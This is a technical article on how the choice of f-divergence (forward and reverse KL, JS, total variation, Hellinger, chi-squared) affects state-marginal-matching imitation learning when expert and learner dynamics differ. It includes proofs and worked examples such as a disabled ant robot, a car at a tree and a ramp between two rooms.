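# Choosing an f-divergence for state-marginal matching when expert and learner have different dynamics

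## State distributions, f-divergences and what changes when the dynamics differ

State-marginal matching is a form of imitation learning, in which an agent learns a behaviour from an expert's example instead of from a hand-written reward. The learner is trained to visit the same states as the expert in the same proportions, not to copy the expert's actions. The training algorithm measures the gap between the two state distributions with a statistical divergence, a number that is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. If the learner can reproduce the expert's distribution exactly, all the usual divergences are zero at that match, and the choice among them affects only how training gets there. If the learner's body or surroundings work differently from the expert's, an exact match may be impossible, and different divergences can then favour different compromises.

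### State marginals and the dynamics behind them

The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution ρ0 over starting states and dynamics T(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It usually also has a reward, which imitation learning has to do without, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A policy π picks an action, possibly at random, given the current state. The policy's state marginal, ρπ, is the relative frequency of each state over many runs. The expert's state marginal is ρE.

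Papers differ slightly in how they define the state distribution. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, use plain frequencies over infinitely many runs. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, count visits in runs of a fixed length and leave out the starting state, which the policy cannot control. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Learning from Observation*, use the discounted version, in which a visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t. Discounting gives early states more weight, so a learner that reaches the expert's destination later than the expert does will have less weight there, even if it stays.

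The discounted version makes it easy to say which distributions are possible at all. A distribution μ(s, a) over state-action pairs belongs to some policy exactly when it is non-negative and satisfies, for every state s,

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

The time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it, either from the initial distribution or from other states. This constraint depends on the dynamics T, so changing T changes the set of state marginals that policies can produce. The expert's marginal ρE satisfies the constraint under the expert's dynamics, but may not satisfy it under the learner's, whatever actions the learner takes.

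Dynamics mismatch means that the same action in the same state leads to different next states for expert and learner. In one experiment by Ni and colleagues, the expert is a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant", a standard test body) that demonstrates running forward, and the learner is a second ant that must move forward with two of its legs disabled and shrunk. The same motor commands move the two bodies differently, and the healthy ant's gait includes leg positions and speeds that the damaged one probably cannot reach. Milder cases are common. Burnwal and colleagues list mechanical faults, a falling battery charge, a change in surface friction and a heavier load, any of which can cause two robots of the same model to behave differently.

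A learner may still be able to match the expert's state distribution perfectly when their dynamics differ. For example, a robot whose motors respond half as strongly can often reproduce a motion by doubling its commands, which is much of the appeal of matching states and ignoring actions. A perfect match becomes impossible when no command can bring the learner to some of the expert's states. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot with a low speed limit imitating a fast one. The slow robot can visit every place the fast one visits, but it can't reach the fast robot's top speeds, which matters if the state includes speed as well as position. Whether a mismatch causes harm therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

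Ignoring actions also causes a problem whichever divergence is used. According to the survey, an expert that circles clockwise and a learner that circles counterclockwise have the same distribution over positions. A method that compares only those distributions therefore cannot distinguish the two.

### The f-divergence and its generators

An f-divergence compares two distributions through their ratio, state by state. Write u = ρE(s)/ρπ(s) for the density ratio, which is above 1 where the learner visits a state less than the expert does. Choose a convex function f on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0, called the generator. Then

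$$D_f(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) = \sum_{s:\,\rho_\pi(s)>0} \rho_\pi(s)\, f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}\right) \;+\; f'(\infty)\;\rho_E\{s:\rho_\pi(s)=0\}.$$

For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. The first term is the average of f(u) over the states the learner visits. When the learner visits every expert state, the average of u is 1, so by Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average) the divergence is at least f(1) = 0.

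The second term covers expert states that the learner never visits, where u would require a division by zero. Its coefficient f′(∞) is the slope of f at large u, defined as the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. If the learner spends a tiny share of time ε in a state where the expert spends ρE, that state contributes ε·f(ρE/ε), which tends to ρE·f′(∞) as ε shrinks to zero. In states that the learner visits and the expert never does, u = 0 and each unit of learner time contributes f(0). The coefficients f′(∞) and f(0) matter most once the dynamics differ.

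| Divergence | Generator f(u) | f(0): cost per unit of learner time in states the expert never visits | f′(∞): cost per unit of expert time in states the learner never visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(ρE ‖ ρπ) | u log u | 0 | ∞ |
| Reverse KL, KL(ρπ ‖ ρE) | −log u | ∞ | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | ½[u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2)] | ½ log 2 | ½ log 2 |
| Total variation | ½∣u − 1∣ | ½ | ½ |
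| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared, χ²(ρE ‖ ρπ) | (u − 1)² | 1 | ∞ |
| Chi-squared, χ²(ρπ ‖ ρE) | (u − 1)²/u | ∞ | 1 |

Forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(ρE/ρπ) over the expert's states, so it penalises missing states that the expert visits. Reverse KL is the average of log(ρπ/ρE) over the learner's states, so it penalises visiting states that the expert avoids. JS is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between them. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) lists some of the same slopes, which are infinite for KL and chi-squared and 1 for Hellinger.

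The zeros in the table depend on the choice of generator, because adding a multiple of (u − 1) to a generator leaves the divergence unchanged but moves penalty from one column to the other. For example, −log u and u − 1 − log u both generate reverse KL, but f′(∞) is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. So the 0 in the reverse KL row does not mean that neglecting expert states goes unpenalized. A learner that neglects some of them has to spend that time in other states, where the first term penalizes it. Changing the generator in this way never changes whether an entry is finite or what the two entries add up to. That sum is also the largest value the divergence can take, a result of Vajda's that *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) restates. JS therefore never exceeds log 2, total variation never exceeds 1 and squared Hellinger never exceeds 2, while both KL directions and both chi-squared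 directions are unbounded.

The order of the arguments varies between papers, and sometimes within one. Ni and colleagues put the expert first, while the survey by Burnwal and colleagues has the learner first. Ghasemipour and colleagues put the expert first in their derivation but the learner first in their table of objectives. Every formula below has the expert first. Swapping the arguments is the same as replacing f(u) with u·f(1/u), which exchanges the last two columns of the table. It turns forward KL into reverse KL and one chi-squared divergence into the other, and leaves JS, total variation and squared Hellinger unchanged.

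Names and scales are also unreliable. The table of divergences in *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) lists "Pearson χ²" with the formula for one direction and the generator for the other. Its JS generator is also twice the formula printed beside it, whereas *On f-Divergences* (2018) has the halved generator used above. The JS discrepancy matters only when comparing values across papers, because a constant factor does not move the minimum. The chi-squared discrepancy is more serious because the two directions become infinite for opposite failures.

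Every f-divergence compares the two distributions state by state and ignores how close states are to each other. It therefore penalises a learner that misses an expert state by a centimetre as much as one that misses it by a kilometre. The Wasserstein distance, which is not an f-divergence, is the smallest average distance that one distribution's mass must be moved to turn it into the other.

### One Gaussian, two peaks

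The usual intuition about the two KL directions comes from a textbook exercise in which a single Gaussian is fitted to a distribution with two separate peaks. If the peaks are equal, centered at −3 and +3, and each has standard deviation 1, the Gaussian that minimizes forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 3.2. It covers both peaks, but its density is highest in the gap between them, where the target has almost no mass. Forward KL is about 0.46 for this wide Gaussian and about 8.3 for a Gaussian that fits one peak and ignores the other. Reverse KL ranks them the other way, at about 0.94 for the wide Gaussian and 0.69 (log 2) for the single-peak one.

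People call the first behaviour mode-covering (spreading over everything the expert does) and the second mode-seeking (concentrating on part of it and avoiding the rest). Ghasemipour and colleagues hypothesise that mode-seeking helps in imitation, particularly when demonstrations are few. They argue that in control it matters most that trajectories are likely under the expert's distribution.

Forward and reverse KL often give more similar fits than the textbook drawing suggests. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians under several divergences. Forward KL gave a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83, reverse KL gave a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 1.63, and JS fell between them. The reverse KL fit shifted and narrowed a little, but it was far from collapsing onto one peak. Each fitted model still did best on the divergence used to train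 it, and they concluded that the choice of divergence has a strong influence when the model family does not contain the true distribution.

The difference between covering and seeking depends on that condition. If the family included the two-peaked target, minimizing either KL direction would recover it exactly. In state-marginal matching, the dynamics can also restrict the available distributions, but this restriction differs from the restriction to Gaussians. The flow constraint above is linear, so if one policy produces the state marginal ρ1 and another produces ρ2, some policy produces any given weighted average of the two. A learner that can reach either peak can therefore divide its time between them, so the dynamics alone never force it to choose one. D_f is also convex in ρπ, so a search over all achievable distributions cannot get stuck at one peak in a local minimum that is not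 global.

The problem can return if the policy class is too narrow. A policy that draws its actions from a single Gaussian will struggle to match an expert that goes left at a fork half the time and right the other half. This limitation comes from the policy and would arise even with identical dynamics. Using "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" to predict what happens when the dynamics differ therefore requires a separate argument.

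### Two ways for the supports to miss each other

The support of a distribution is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. Different dynamics can make the expert's and the learner's supports differ in two ways, and these affect different columns of the table.

An unreachable expert state is one that the expert visits but no learner policy can. Suppose the expert divides its time equally between states A and B, and the learner can only be in A. Then u = ½ in A, and the half of the expert's mass in B enters the divergence through the f′(∞) term. Forward KL is infinite, reverse KL is log 2 (about 0.69), total variation is ½ and JS is about 0.22.

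Unavoidable non-expert states are states that the learner must pass through but the expert never visits. Suppose the expert spends all its time in A, while the learner's dynamics force it to spend half its time in a corridor C. Now u = 2 in A and u = 0 in C, so the f(0) column applies. Reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is log 2. Total variation and JS are again ½ and about 0.22, since they penalize the two failures equally.

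In both examples the learner has no choice, so an infinite value there says nothing about the quality of its policy. The same goes for larger problems. If some expert states are unreachable, forward KL is infinite for every policy, and taken literally it ranks none of them above any other. If some non-expert states are unavoidable, reverse KL has the same defect. A damaged robot may well suffer both at once, unable to take up the healthy gait and unable to avoid dragging its bad legs, and then only the bounded divergences stay finite. (Practical algorithms estimate density ratios from samples and so return finite numbers anyway, but those numbers then depend on the estimator as well as on f.)

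Even when the supports overlap completely, the learner may be unable to match the expert's state distribution. A robot on a slippery floor might reach every state that the expert reaches but be unable to stay in some of them for long. Suppose the expert spends half its time in a state and the learner manages only a thousandth. Then u is 500, and that state contributes ½ × log 500, about 3.1, to the forward KL. This contribution is large but finite, and it falls if the learner finds a way to stay longer.

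### Matching in new dynamics, or carrying a reward into them

Imitation under different dynamics can mean two different problems. In the first, the learner trains in its own dynamics and tries to match ρE there. The divergence is computed on distributions that the learner can produce. An exact match may not exist, and the generator determines which imperfect match counts as best. Everything above about supports applies directly.

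In the second, training has two stages. An algorithm first learns a reward in the expert's own dynamics, where the expert's policy achieves ρE. A new policy is then trained on that reward in the new dynamics. This second stage doesn't use the divergence, because the new policy is trained only to maximize reward, whether or not its state distribution matches the expert's. So the choice of f can affect the new policy only through the reward learned in the first stage.

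This kind of reuse requires a stationary reward, which is a fixed reward function that yields the matching policy when a new policy trains on it from scratch. The main algorithms differ in whether they supply one. SMM, which Lisa Lee and colleagues introduced in 2019 along with the name "state marginal matching", minimises reverse KL between the learner's states and a target distribution. It keeps a historical average of its policies instead of a reward. For most choices of f, f-MAX, from Ghasemipour and colleagues, alternates between training a classifier to tell expert from learner and training the policy on a signal derived from that classifier. f-IRL, from Ni and colleagues, adjusts the parameters of a reward function by gradient descent on the f-divergence, so it ends with a stationary reward.

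The disabled-ant experiment belongs to the second problem. The reward came from a healthy ant's demonstrations, and a new policy trained on it moved the disabled ant forward, whereas a directly transferred policy failed. Ni and colleagues also adapt a theoretical argument for such transfer from earlier work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. If the expert's true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward already produces the optimal behaviour in the training dynamics, and those dynamics link all states to one another in a certain technical sense, then the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant and remains correct under any other dynamics. This result does not depend on the generator f, so under those assumptions forward KL, reverse KL and JS should all transfer equally well. Any difference in practice would have to come from imperfect training or a failed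 assumption. The first problem has no such guarantee, because there the best achievable match can depend on f.

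## Theory: the best match when some expert states cannot be reached

Suppose the learner can visit only a set R of states, but can produce any distribution it likes over R. Let m be the share of the expert's time spent in R, so the expert spends the remaining 1 − m in states that the learner cannot visit. In this simplest case the choice of f-divergence makes almost no difference to what the learner should do. It should ignore the unreachable states and divide its time among the reachable ones in the expert's own proportions. The resulting distribution is

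$$q(s) = \frac{\rho_E(s)}{m}\ \text{ for } s \in R, \qquad q(s) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

which is the expert's distribution conditioned on being in R.

Suppose the expert spends 40% of its time in state A, 30% in B and 30% in C. The learner cannot reach C, but it can reach A, B and a fourth state D that the expert never visits, such as a fallen posture. Then m = 0.7, and under q the learner spends 4/7 of its time (about 57%) in A and 3/7 (about 43%) in B.

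### The proof

Start with a learner that visits every expert state in R. The unreachable states add (1 − m)·f′(∞) to the divergence, whatever the learner does. The rest of the divergence is the average of f(u) over the learner's states. When the learner can visit every expert state, the average of u = ρE/ρπ is 1, but here the sum of ρE runs only over R, so the average is m. Jensen's inequality then gives

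$$D_f(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) \;\ge\; f(m) + (1-m)\,f'(\infty).$$

If f is strictly convex, Jensen's inequality holds with equality only when u has the same value in every state the learner visits. That value must be the average, m, so ρπ = ρE/m = q.

A learner could also skip some expert states it can reach. If the expert spends a share n of its time in those states, the average of u drops to m − n and the bound becomes f(m − n) + (1 − m + n)·f′(∞). The slope of a strictly convex function at any finite u is below its limit f′(∞), so f(m) − f(m − n) is less than n·f′(∞) and the new bound is larger than the old one. Skipping reachable expert states therefore never helps, and q is the only minimiser whenever the minimum is finite.

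Only the value of the minimum depends on f. With natural logarithms the values are:

| Divergence | Minimum for general m | At m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ∞ | ∞ |
| Reverse KL | −log m | 0.357 |
| JS, with the generator in f-IRL | 2 log 2 + m log m − (1 + m) log(1 + m) | 0.235 |
| JS, usual definition | half of the above | 0.117 |
| Total variation | 1 − m | 0.300 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2 − 2√m | 0.327 |
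| Chi-squared, χ²(ρE ‖ ρπ) | ∞ | ∞ |
| Chi-squared, χ²(ρπ ‖ ρE) | (1 − m)/m | 0.429 |

The two JS rows differ because Ni and colleagues leave out the factor of ½. The same policy produces every number in the last column, so the differences between them don't measure the quality of the imitation. A training run that levels off at a reverse KL of 0.357 may already have found the best policy available. If it has, the share of the expert's behaviour within the learner's reach can be calculated from the plateau as exp(−0.357) ≈ 0.7.

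The result requires m > 0. For example, if the state includes speed and the expert always drove faster than the robot can, the two distributions have no state in common. Every policy then gets the maximum value f(0) + f′(∞), so no f-divergence gives any guidance.

### Why total variation has many minimisers

Total variation also reaches its minimum at q, but it does so at many other distributions too. Its generator, ½|u − 1|, consists of two straight lines that meet at u = 1. Jensen's inequality holds with equality on a straight line, so a learner reaches the minimum if it visits every reachable expert state and has u ≤ 1 in every state it visits, meaning that it spends at least as much time there as the expert does.

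In the example, to minimise total variation, the learner has to spend 40% of its time in A and 30% in B, but it can spend the remaining 30%, which the expert spent in C, in any states it can reach. Total variation is 0.30 whether all of that time goes to A or to the fallen posture D, so a robot could lie on the floor 30% of the time and still be optimal. A strictly convex generator rules this out, since u would be 1 in A and B but 0 in D, and equality in Jensen's inequality requires a constant u.

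### Making forward KL usable again

Forward KL's infinite value here looks like a reason to reject it, but the infinite part is the same for every policy. The sum splits into reachable and unreachable states:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) = \underbrace{\sum_{s \in R} \rho_E(s)\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}}_{m \log m \;+\; m\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \rho_\pi)} \;+\; \sum_{s \notin R} \rho_E(s)\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}.$$

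The expression under the brace comes from writing ρE(s) as m·q(s). In the second sum, ρπ(s) is 0 for every policy, so the choice of policy cannot change this sum. If the designer drops it, the remaining objective is smallest when ρπ = q. In practice, this means discarding the demonstration data from unreachable states and fitting the rest by maximum likelihood. The remaining objective can be negative (its minimum in the example is 0.7 log 0.7, about −0.25), so it is no longer a divergence, but it still ranks policies.

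Dropping those states requires knowing which ones they are. Another option is to replace the learner's probability outside R with a small fixed floor ε. The second sum is then finite and still the same for every policy, so the choice of ε doesn't change which policy is best. It does change the total a lot. State C adds 0.3·log(0.3/ε), which is about 3.78 when ε is one in a million and about 5.86 when ε is one in a billion.

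A designer who doesn't know R can apply the floor to every state, but then the penalty for ignoring a reachable state is also finite, and the learner may gain by ignoring rare ones. With finitely many states, q remains the best match as long as it gives each reachable expert state more than e (about 2.7) times the floor. Smoothing the learner's samples with a kernel is riskier. A kernel spreads some of the learner's probability beyond the edge of R, and the amount that lands on an unreachable state depends on how close the learner stays to that edge. The unreachable part is then no longer constant, and it draws the learner towards the edge.

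An algorithm that follows the gradient of forward KL never has to compute the infinite constant. Ni and colleagues derive the exact gradient for f-IRL as a covariance over the learner's own trajectories, so it has no terms for unreachable states. Each visited state contributes a function of u. For forward KL this function is −u, which is finite. At q, u equals m in every state the learner visits, so the function is constant and the gradient is zero for every differentiable f.

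The usual warning about mode-covering does not apply here either. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) consider demonstrations that pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A learner with a Gaussian policy often hits the tree if it minimises forward KL, but picks one side if it minimises reverse KL. Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL because a learner that cannot reduce the divergence to zero should at least fail safely.

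Now suppose the policy is unrestricted, but a steering fault prevents the learner from turning left. If we count only the states after the fork, the left-hand route holds half of the expert's time, so m = ½. R contains the right-hand route and the collision with the tree, and q puts all of the learner's time on the right-hand route. Reverse KL, JS and forward KL without its constant all give this answer, so the learner never hits the tree.

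### The same result in belief updating

Statisticians and philosophers knew this mathematics long before anyone applied it to imitation. In minimum-divergence updating, a person starts with a prior distribution, learns something, and moves to the closest distribution consistent with the new information. Here the expert's distribution is the prior, the learner's is the updated belief, and "the state is in R" is the new information. By the result above, ordinary conditioning is the smallest possible change of belief under every strictly convex f-divergence that stays finite.

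Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied KL with the new distribution first, which is reverse KL in the notation used here. He proved that if a set of distributions is convex and closed, and at least one member has finite divergence from the reference distribution, then exactly one member is closest to the reference. He also showed that when linear constraints define the set, the closest member's density relative to the reference is a constant times the exponential of a function built from the constraints, except where the density is zero. Conditioning on R is the special case where the only constraint is that R has probability 1. The function is then constant on R, so the closest distribution is the reference rescaled on R and zero elsewhere. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*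 (2025) derives the conditional probability directly as the unique solution of this KL problem, first for finite collections of events and then for general spaces.

Csiszar's first theorem also says something about dynamics that leave the learner less free. The achievable state marginals form a convex set, because the flow constraint is linear, and with finitely many states the set is closed. So reverse KL has exactly one best match under any dynamics, as long as at least one policy can stay entirely within the states the expert visits. If ρ* is that best match, his analogue of Pythagoras' theorem gives, for every policy,

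$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_E).$$

If a policy's reverse KL is within 0.01 of the minimum, its reverse KL to the best match is therefore also at most 0.01. When R is the only restriction, the inequality becomes an equality and its last term is −log m.

*Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) covers a more general form of updating called Jeffrey's rule, in which evidence changes the probabilities of a few broad categories but not the proportions within each category. Conditioning on R is the case with two categories, R and everything else, where R ends up with probability 1. The Jensen argument extends to the general rule when applied to each category separately. So if the dynamics fix the total time a learner spends in each region but leave the learner free to divide that time among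 the region's states, the best match keeps the expert's proportions within every region the expert visits, again for every strictly convex f with a finite minimum.

The converse also holds, according to the preprint *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026). Trésor and colleagues require an inference method to give the same answer to equivalent statements of a problem. Among methods that minimise an additive divergence (roughly, one that sums separate contributions from separate states), they find that only the f-divergences are compatible with Bayesian conditioning. If that is right, agreement on q distinguishes the f-divergences from other additive divergences but gives no reason to prefer one f-divergence over another. To arrive at KL alone, they add two requirements about keeping different kinds of information separate.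 Those requirements concern good reasoning from evidence, and it is far from obvious that a robot with a damaged leg should satisfy them when it chooses how to walk. Unlike q, the best match under the Wasserstein distance would assign the expert's time in C to the nearest reachable state.

### The assumption that carries the result

The divergences share a best match, but they rank the other policies differently. Here are four learners from the example, with JS in its usual definition and forward KL without the unreachable part:

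| Learner's time | Reverse KL | Forward KL, reachable part | JS | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 57%, B 43% (this is q) | 0.357 | −0.250 | 0.117 | 0.30 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.392 | −0.224 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| A 40%, B 30%, D 30% | ∞ | 0 | 0.208 | 0.30 |
| A 100% | 0.916 | ∞ | 0.274 | 0.60 |

In the last two rows, reverse KL ranks the learner that stays in A and neglects B above the one that spends 30% of its time on the floor, while forward KL and JS rank them the other way round. This disagreement matters only if training stops early when q is available, but when q is unavailable, the choice of f can determine which of the remaining policies ranks best.

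The proof requires only that the learner can produce q, not every distribution on R, because the lower bound holds for every learner confined to R. With finitely many states and known dynamics, a designer can check whether q is achievable by using standard linear programming to look for a non-negative μ(s, a) that satisfies the flow constraint under the learner's dynamics and sums over actions to q(s).

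Even the car at the tree passes this test only because the count began after the fork. Suppose the count also includes the road leading up to the fork. All of the expert's runs use that road but only half then turn right, so the expert spends twice as much time on each metre of the approach as on each metre of the right-hand route. Conditioning preserves that ratio. A learner that drives at a steady speed and always turns right spends equal time on each metre of both, so it cannot produce q.

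## Theory: the best match when reaching one expert state means passing through others

The car at the tree cannot take the right-hand route without first driving the approach road. Most learners face limits of this kind, because they must pass through some states to reach others and so cannot spend time in one without spending time in the others. When this prevents the learner from matching the expert's conditioned distribution, the divergences no longer share a best match, and minimizing different divergences leads to different policies.

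### Why the achievable marginals form a convex set

The flow constraint describes how reaching one state can require passing through others. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives its step-by-step form for episodes of fixed length. The probability of being in state s at step h is the sum, over all state-action pairs at step h − 1, of each pair's probability times the chance that it leads to s.

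With finitely many states and actions, these are linear equations plus the requirement that no probability is negative. Their solutions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this result to Kallenberg (1994). Each point in the polytope is a distribution over state-action pairs, and summing its probabilities over the actions in each state gives a state marginal. This sum is linear, and a linear image of a polytope is also a polytope, as *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in a proof about achievable rewards. The achievable state marginals therefore form a convex polytope too.

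A learner can average the marginals of two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each episode to decide which one to follow. Averaging the policies' action probabilities gives a different result. Suppose B lies beyond two forks, and one policy always goes on at both while the other always turns back. A policy that goes on with probability ½ at each fork reaches B in only a quarter of the episodes. To reach B in half of them, as the coin toss does, the learner should go on with probability ½ at the first fork and always go on at the second. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, obtain such a policy by averaging the two state-action distributions, then dividing the time spent on each action in a state by the total time in that state. Only the first policy ever reaches the second fork, so only its choice counts there.

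### What convexity does to the two-peaks picture

The convexity that rules out false local minima applies to a search over state marginals, but training algorithms usually adjust the policy instead. The problem is not convex in the action probabilities, as the two forks illustrate. Gradient search over policies can still work, because Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that, under certain conditions, every stationary point is a global optimum. Matching a demonstrated state marginal under KL is one of their examples.

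However, for a policy that stores separate action probabilities for each state, the theorem requires every state to have a positive probability of starting an episode. Suppose instead that every episode starts at the first fork and the learner turns back at both forks. A small change at the second fork has no effect, because the learner never gets there. A small change at the first only adds time on the road between the forks, which increases JS if the expert never uses that road. The learner can therefore stay stuck, even though continuing at both forks would be better. The theorem also requires an objective that is continuous around the achievable distributions, but reverse KL jumps to infinity as soon as the learner enters a state with no expert density. *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (2021), which relies on the same hidden convexity,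 assumes a parameterisation that can represent any policy, which a small neural network may not be able to do.

So false optima can still occur in practice, but they come from the search or the policy class. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, shows how a restricted family creates them, using two binary variables that always agree. Both are 0 with probability ¼ and both are 1 with probability ¾. If the approximation must treat the variables as independent, reverse KL has two local minima, one at each shared value, and the better one gives no probability to both being 0. A mixture of the two would fit perfectly, but the approximating family excludes it because it makes the variables dependent. A learner that can choose between policies at random can produce the mixture.

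A policy that covers only one of two equal modes has a reverse KL of log 2, which a learner that can visit both avoids. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, therefore goes too far in claiming that a policy can collapse to a single mode under reverse KL without penalty. The same paper uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the forward KL is δ, no mode's probability falls short of its target by more than √(δ/2). The inequality also holds with the arguments swapped, so a small reverse KL gives the same guarantee. Minimizing forward KL and minimizing reverse KL can lead to very different policies only when something keeps the learner's state distribution far from the expert's.

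In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about training with a KL penalty, a common method for language models. In this kind of training, the penalty also changes the target distribution. The 2026 version of their work shows that when the penalty is weak, both KL directions tend to give targets concentrated on a single high-reward region.

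Reverse KL is still "zero-forcing" for state marginals. Minka uses this term because a zero in the target forces a zero in the approximation. Convexity doesn't change this. If the learner can only reach an expert state through a state the expert never visits, minimising reverse KL makes it give up the expert state.

### Two rooms and a ramp

Suppose a legged robot works in two rooms on different floors. It spends 40% of its time in the lower room, A, 40% in the upper room, B, and 20% on the stairs. The learner is a wheeled robot that cannot use the stairs, but it can get to B by a ramp, M, which the expert never uses. In each episode the learner either stays in A, or spends a third of its time on the ramp and two thirds in B. Let x be the share of episodes in which it goes to B. Then

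$$\rho_\pi(A) = 1-x, \qquad \rho_\pi(M) = \frac{x}{3}, \qquad \rho_\pi(B) = \frac{2x}{3}.$$

Conditioning the expert's distribution on the reachable states gives half the time in A, half in B and none on the ramp. No value of x achieves this.

Without the constant for the unreachable stairs, forward KL is

$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{1-x} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{2x/3},$$

which is smallest when (1 − x)·x is largest, at x = 0.50. The learner then spends 50% of its time in A, 17% on the ramp and 33% in B.

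Reverse KL is infinite for every x above 0, because the learner then spends time on the ramp, where the expert has no density. Its minimum is at x = 0, where the learner never leaves A and the divergence is log 2.5, about 0.92.

For JS, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1-x}{1.4-x} = \left(\frac{5x}{5x+3}\right)^{2/3},$$

and the solution is x ≈ 0.46. The difference from forward KL is slight. JS is 0.1308 at its own minimum and 0.1314 at x = 0.50, a gap that a noisy training run would hardly detect, whereas staying in A gives 0.274.

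Minka's paper works with a family of divergences indexed by a number α, which connects these answers. Up to constant factors, the family contains reverse KL at α = 0, squared Hellinger at ½, forward KL at 1 and χ²(ρE ‖ ρπ) at 2. For every positive α, the best x in the ramp example satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha},$$

again after dropping the stairs where their cost is infinite. This gives 0.55 at α = 2, 0.50 at α = 1, 0.40 at α = ½ and 0.025 at α = 0.1, and x tends to 0 as α does. The zero under reverse KL is thus the end of a continuous path, along which time on the ramp costs more and more relative to neglected expert time.

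These answers describe the best policy, but not a reward that leads to it. A reward that depends only on the current state and action gives each kind of episode a fixed total. The best policy always chooses the kind with the higher total, and if the totals tie, every x is optimal, so no such reward singles out x = 0.50. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that some convex objectives have no stationary reward whose optimal policies are exactly the minimisers. They instead change the reward each round and average the resulting policies. In the ramp example, the reward would favour B after rounds with too much time in A, and A after rounds with too much time on the ramp. The bonus for random actions that maximum-entropy methods add to the reward can also break the tie.

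### A trace of expert time on the ramp

Now suppose the legged robot occasionally uses the ramp. Let ε be the share of its time spent there, taken from the 20% on the stairs. The best values of x become:

| Divergence | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, reachable part | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| JS | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
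| Total variation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| χ²(ρE ‖ ρπ), reachable part | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| χ²(ρπ ‖ ρE) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

Only the two divergences with an infinite f(0) change drastically. (Total variation gives 0.60 because the learner then spends exactly 40% of its time in each room, as the expert does, with the remaining 20% on the ramp.)

The reverse KL column can be worked out by hand, because the two kinds of episode share no states. Let K_A be the reverse KL of a learner that always stays in A, and K_B that of a learner that always goes to B. A learner that mixes them has

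$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) = (1-x)K_A + xK_B + x\log x + (1-x)\log(1-x).$$

The first two terms average the reverse KLs of the two pure policies, and the last two are negative for any mixture, so mixing lowers the total below that average. The minimum is at x/(1 − x) = exp(K_A − K_B). At ε = 1%, K_A is 0.916 and K_B is 1.509, so the odds of going to B are 0.55 and x is 0.36. The best mixture includes both kinds of episode, even though going to B has a clearly higher reverse KL. The mixture's reverse KL is 0.476, well below that of either pure policy.

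K_B contains the term (1/3)·log(1/ε), where 1/3 is the fraction of a B episode spent on the ramp. The odds of going to B therefore shrink as the cube root of ε, so a thousandfold drop in the expert's time on the ramp makes them only ten times smaller. The learner can thus use the ramp far more than the expert does. At ε = 1% it spends about 12% of its time there, and at ε = 0.01% about 3.5%, which is about 350 times the expert's share. Reverse KL keeps a learner out of states the expert never enters, but it penalizes visits to states the expert rarely enters much less.

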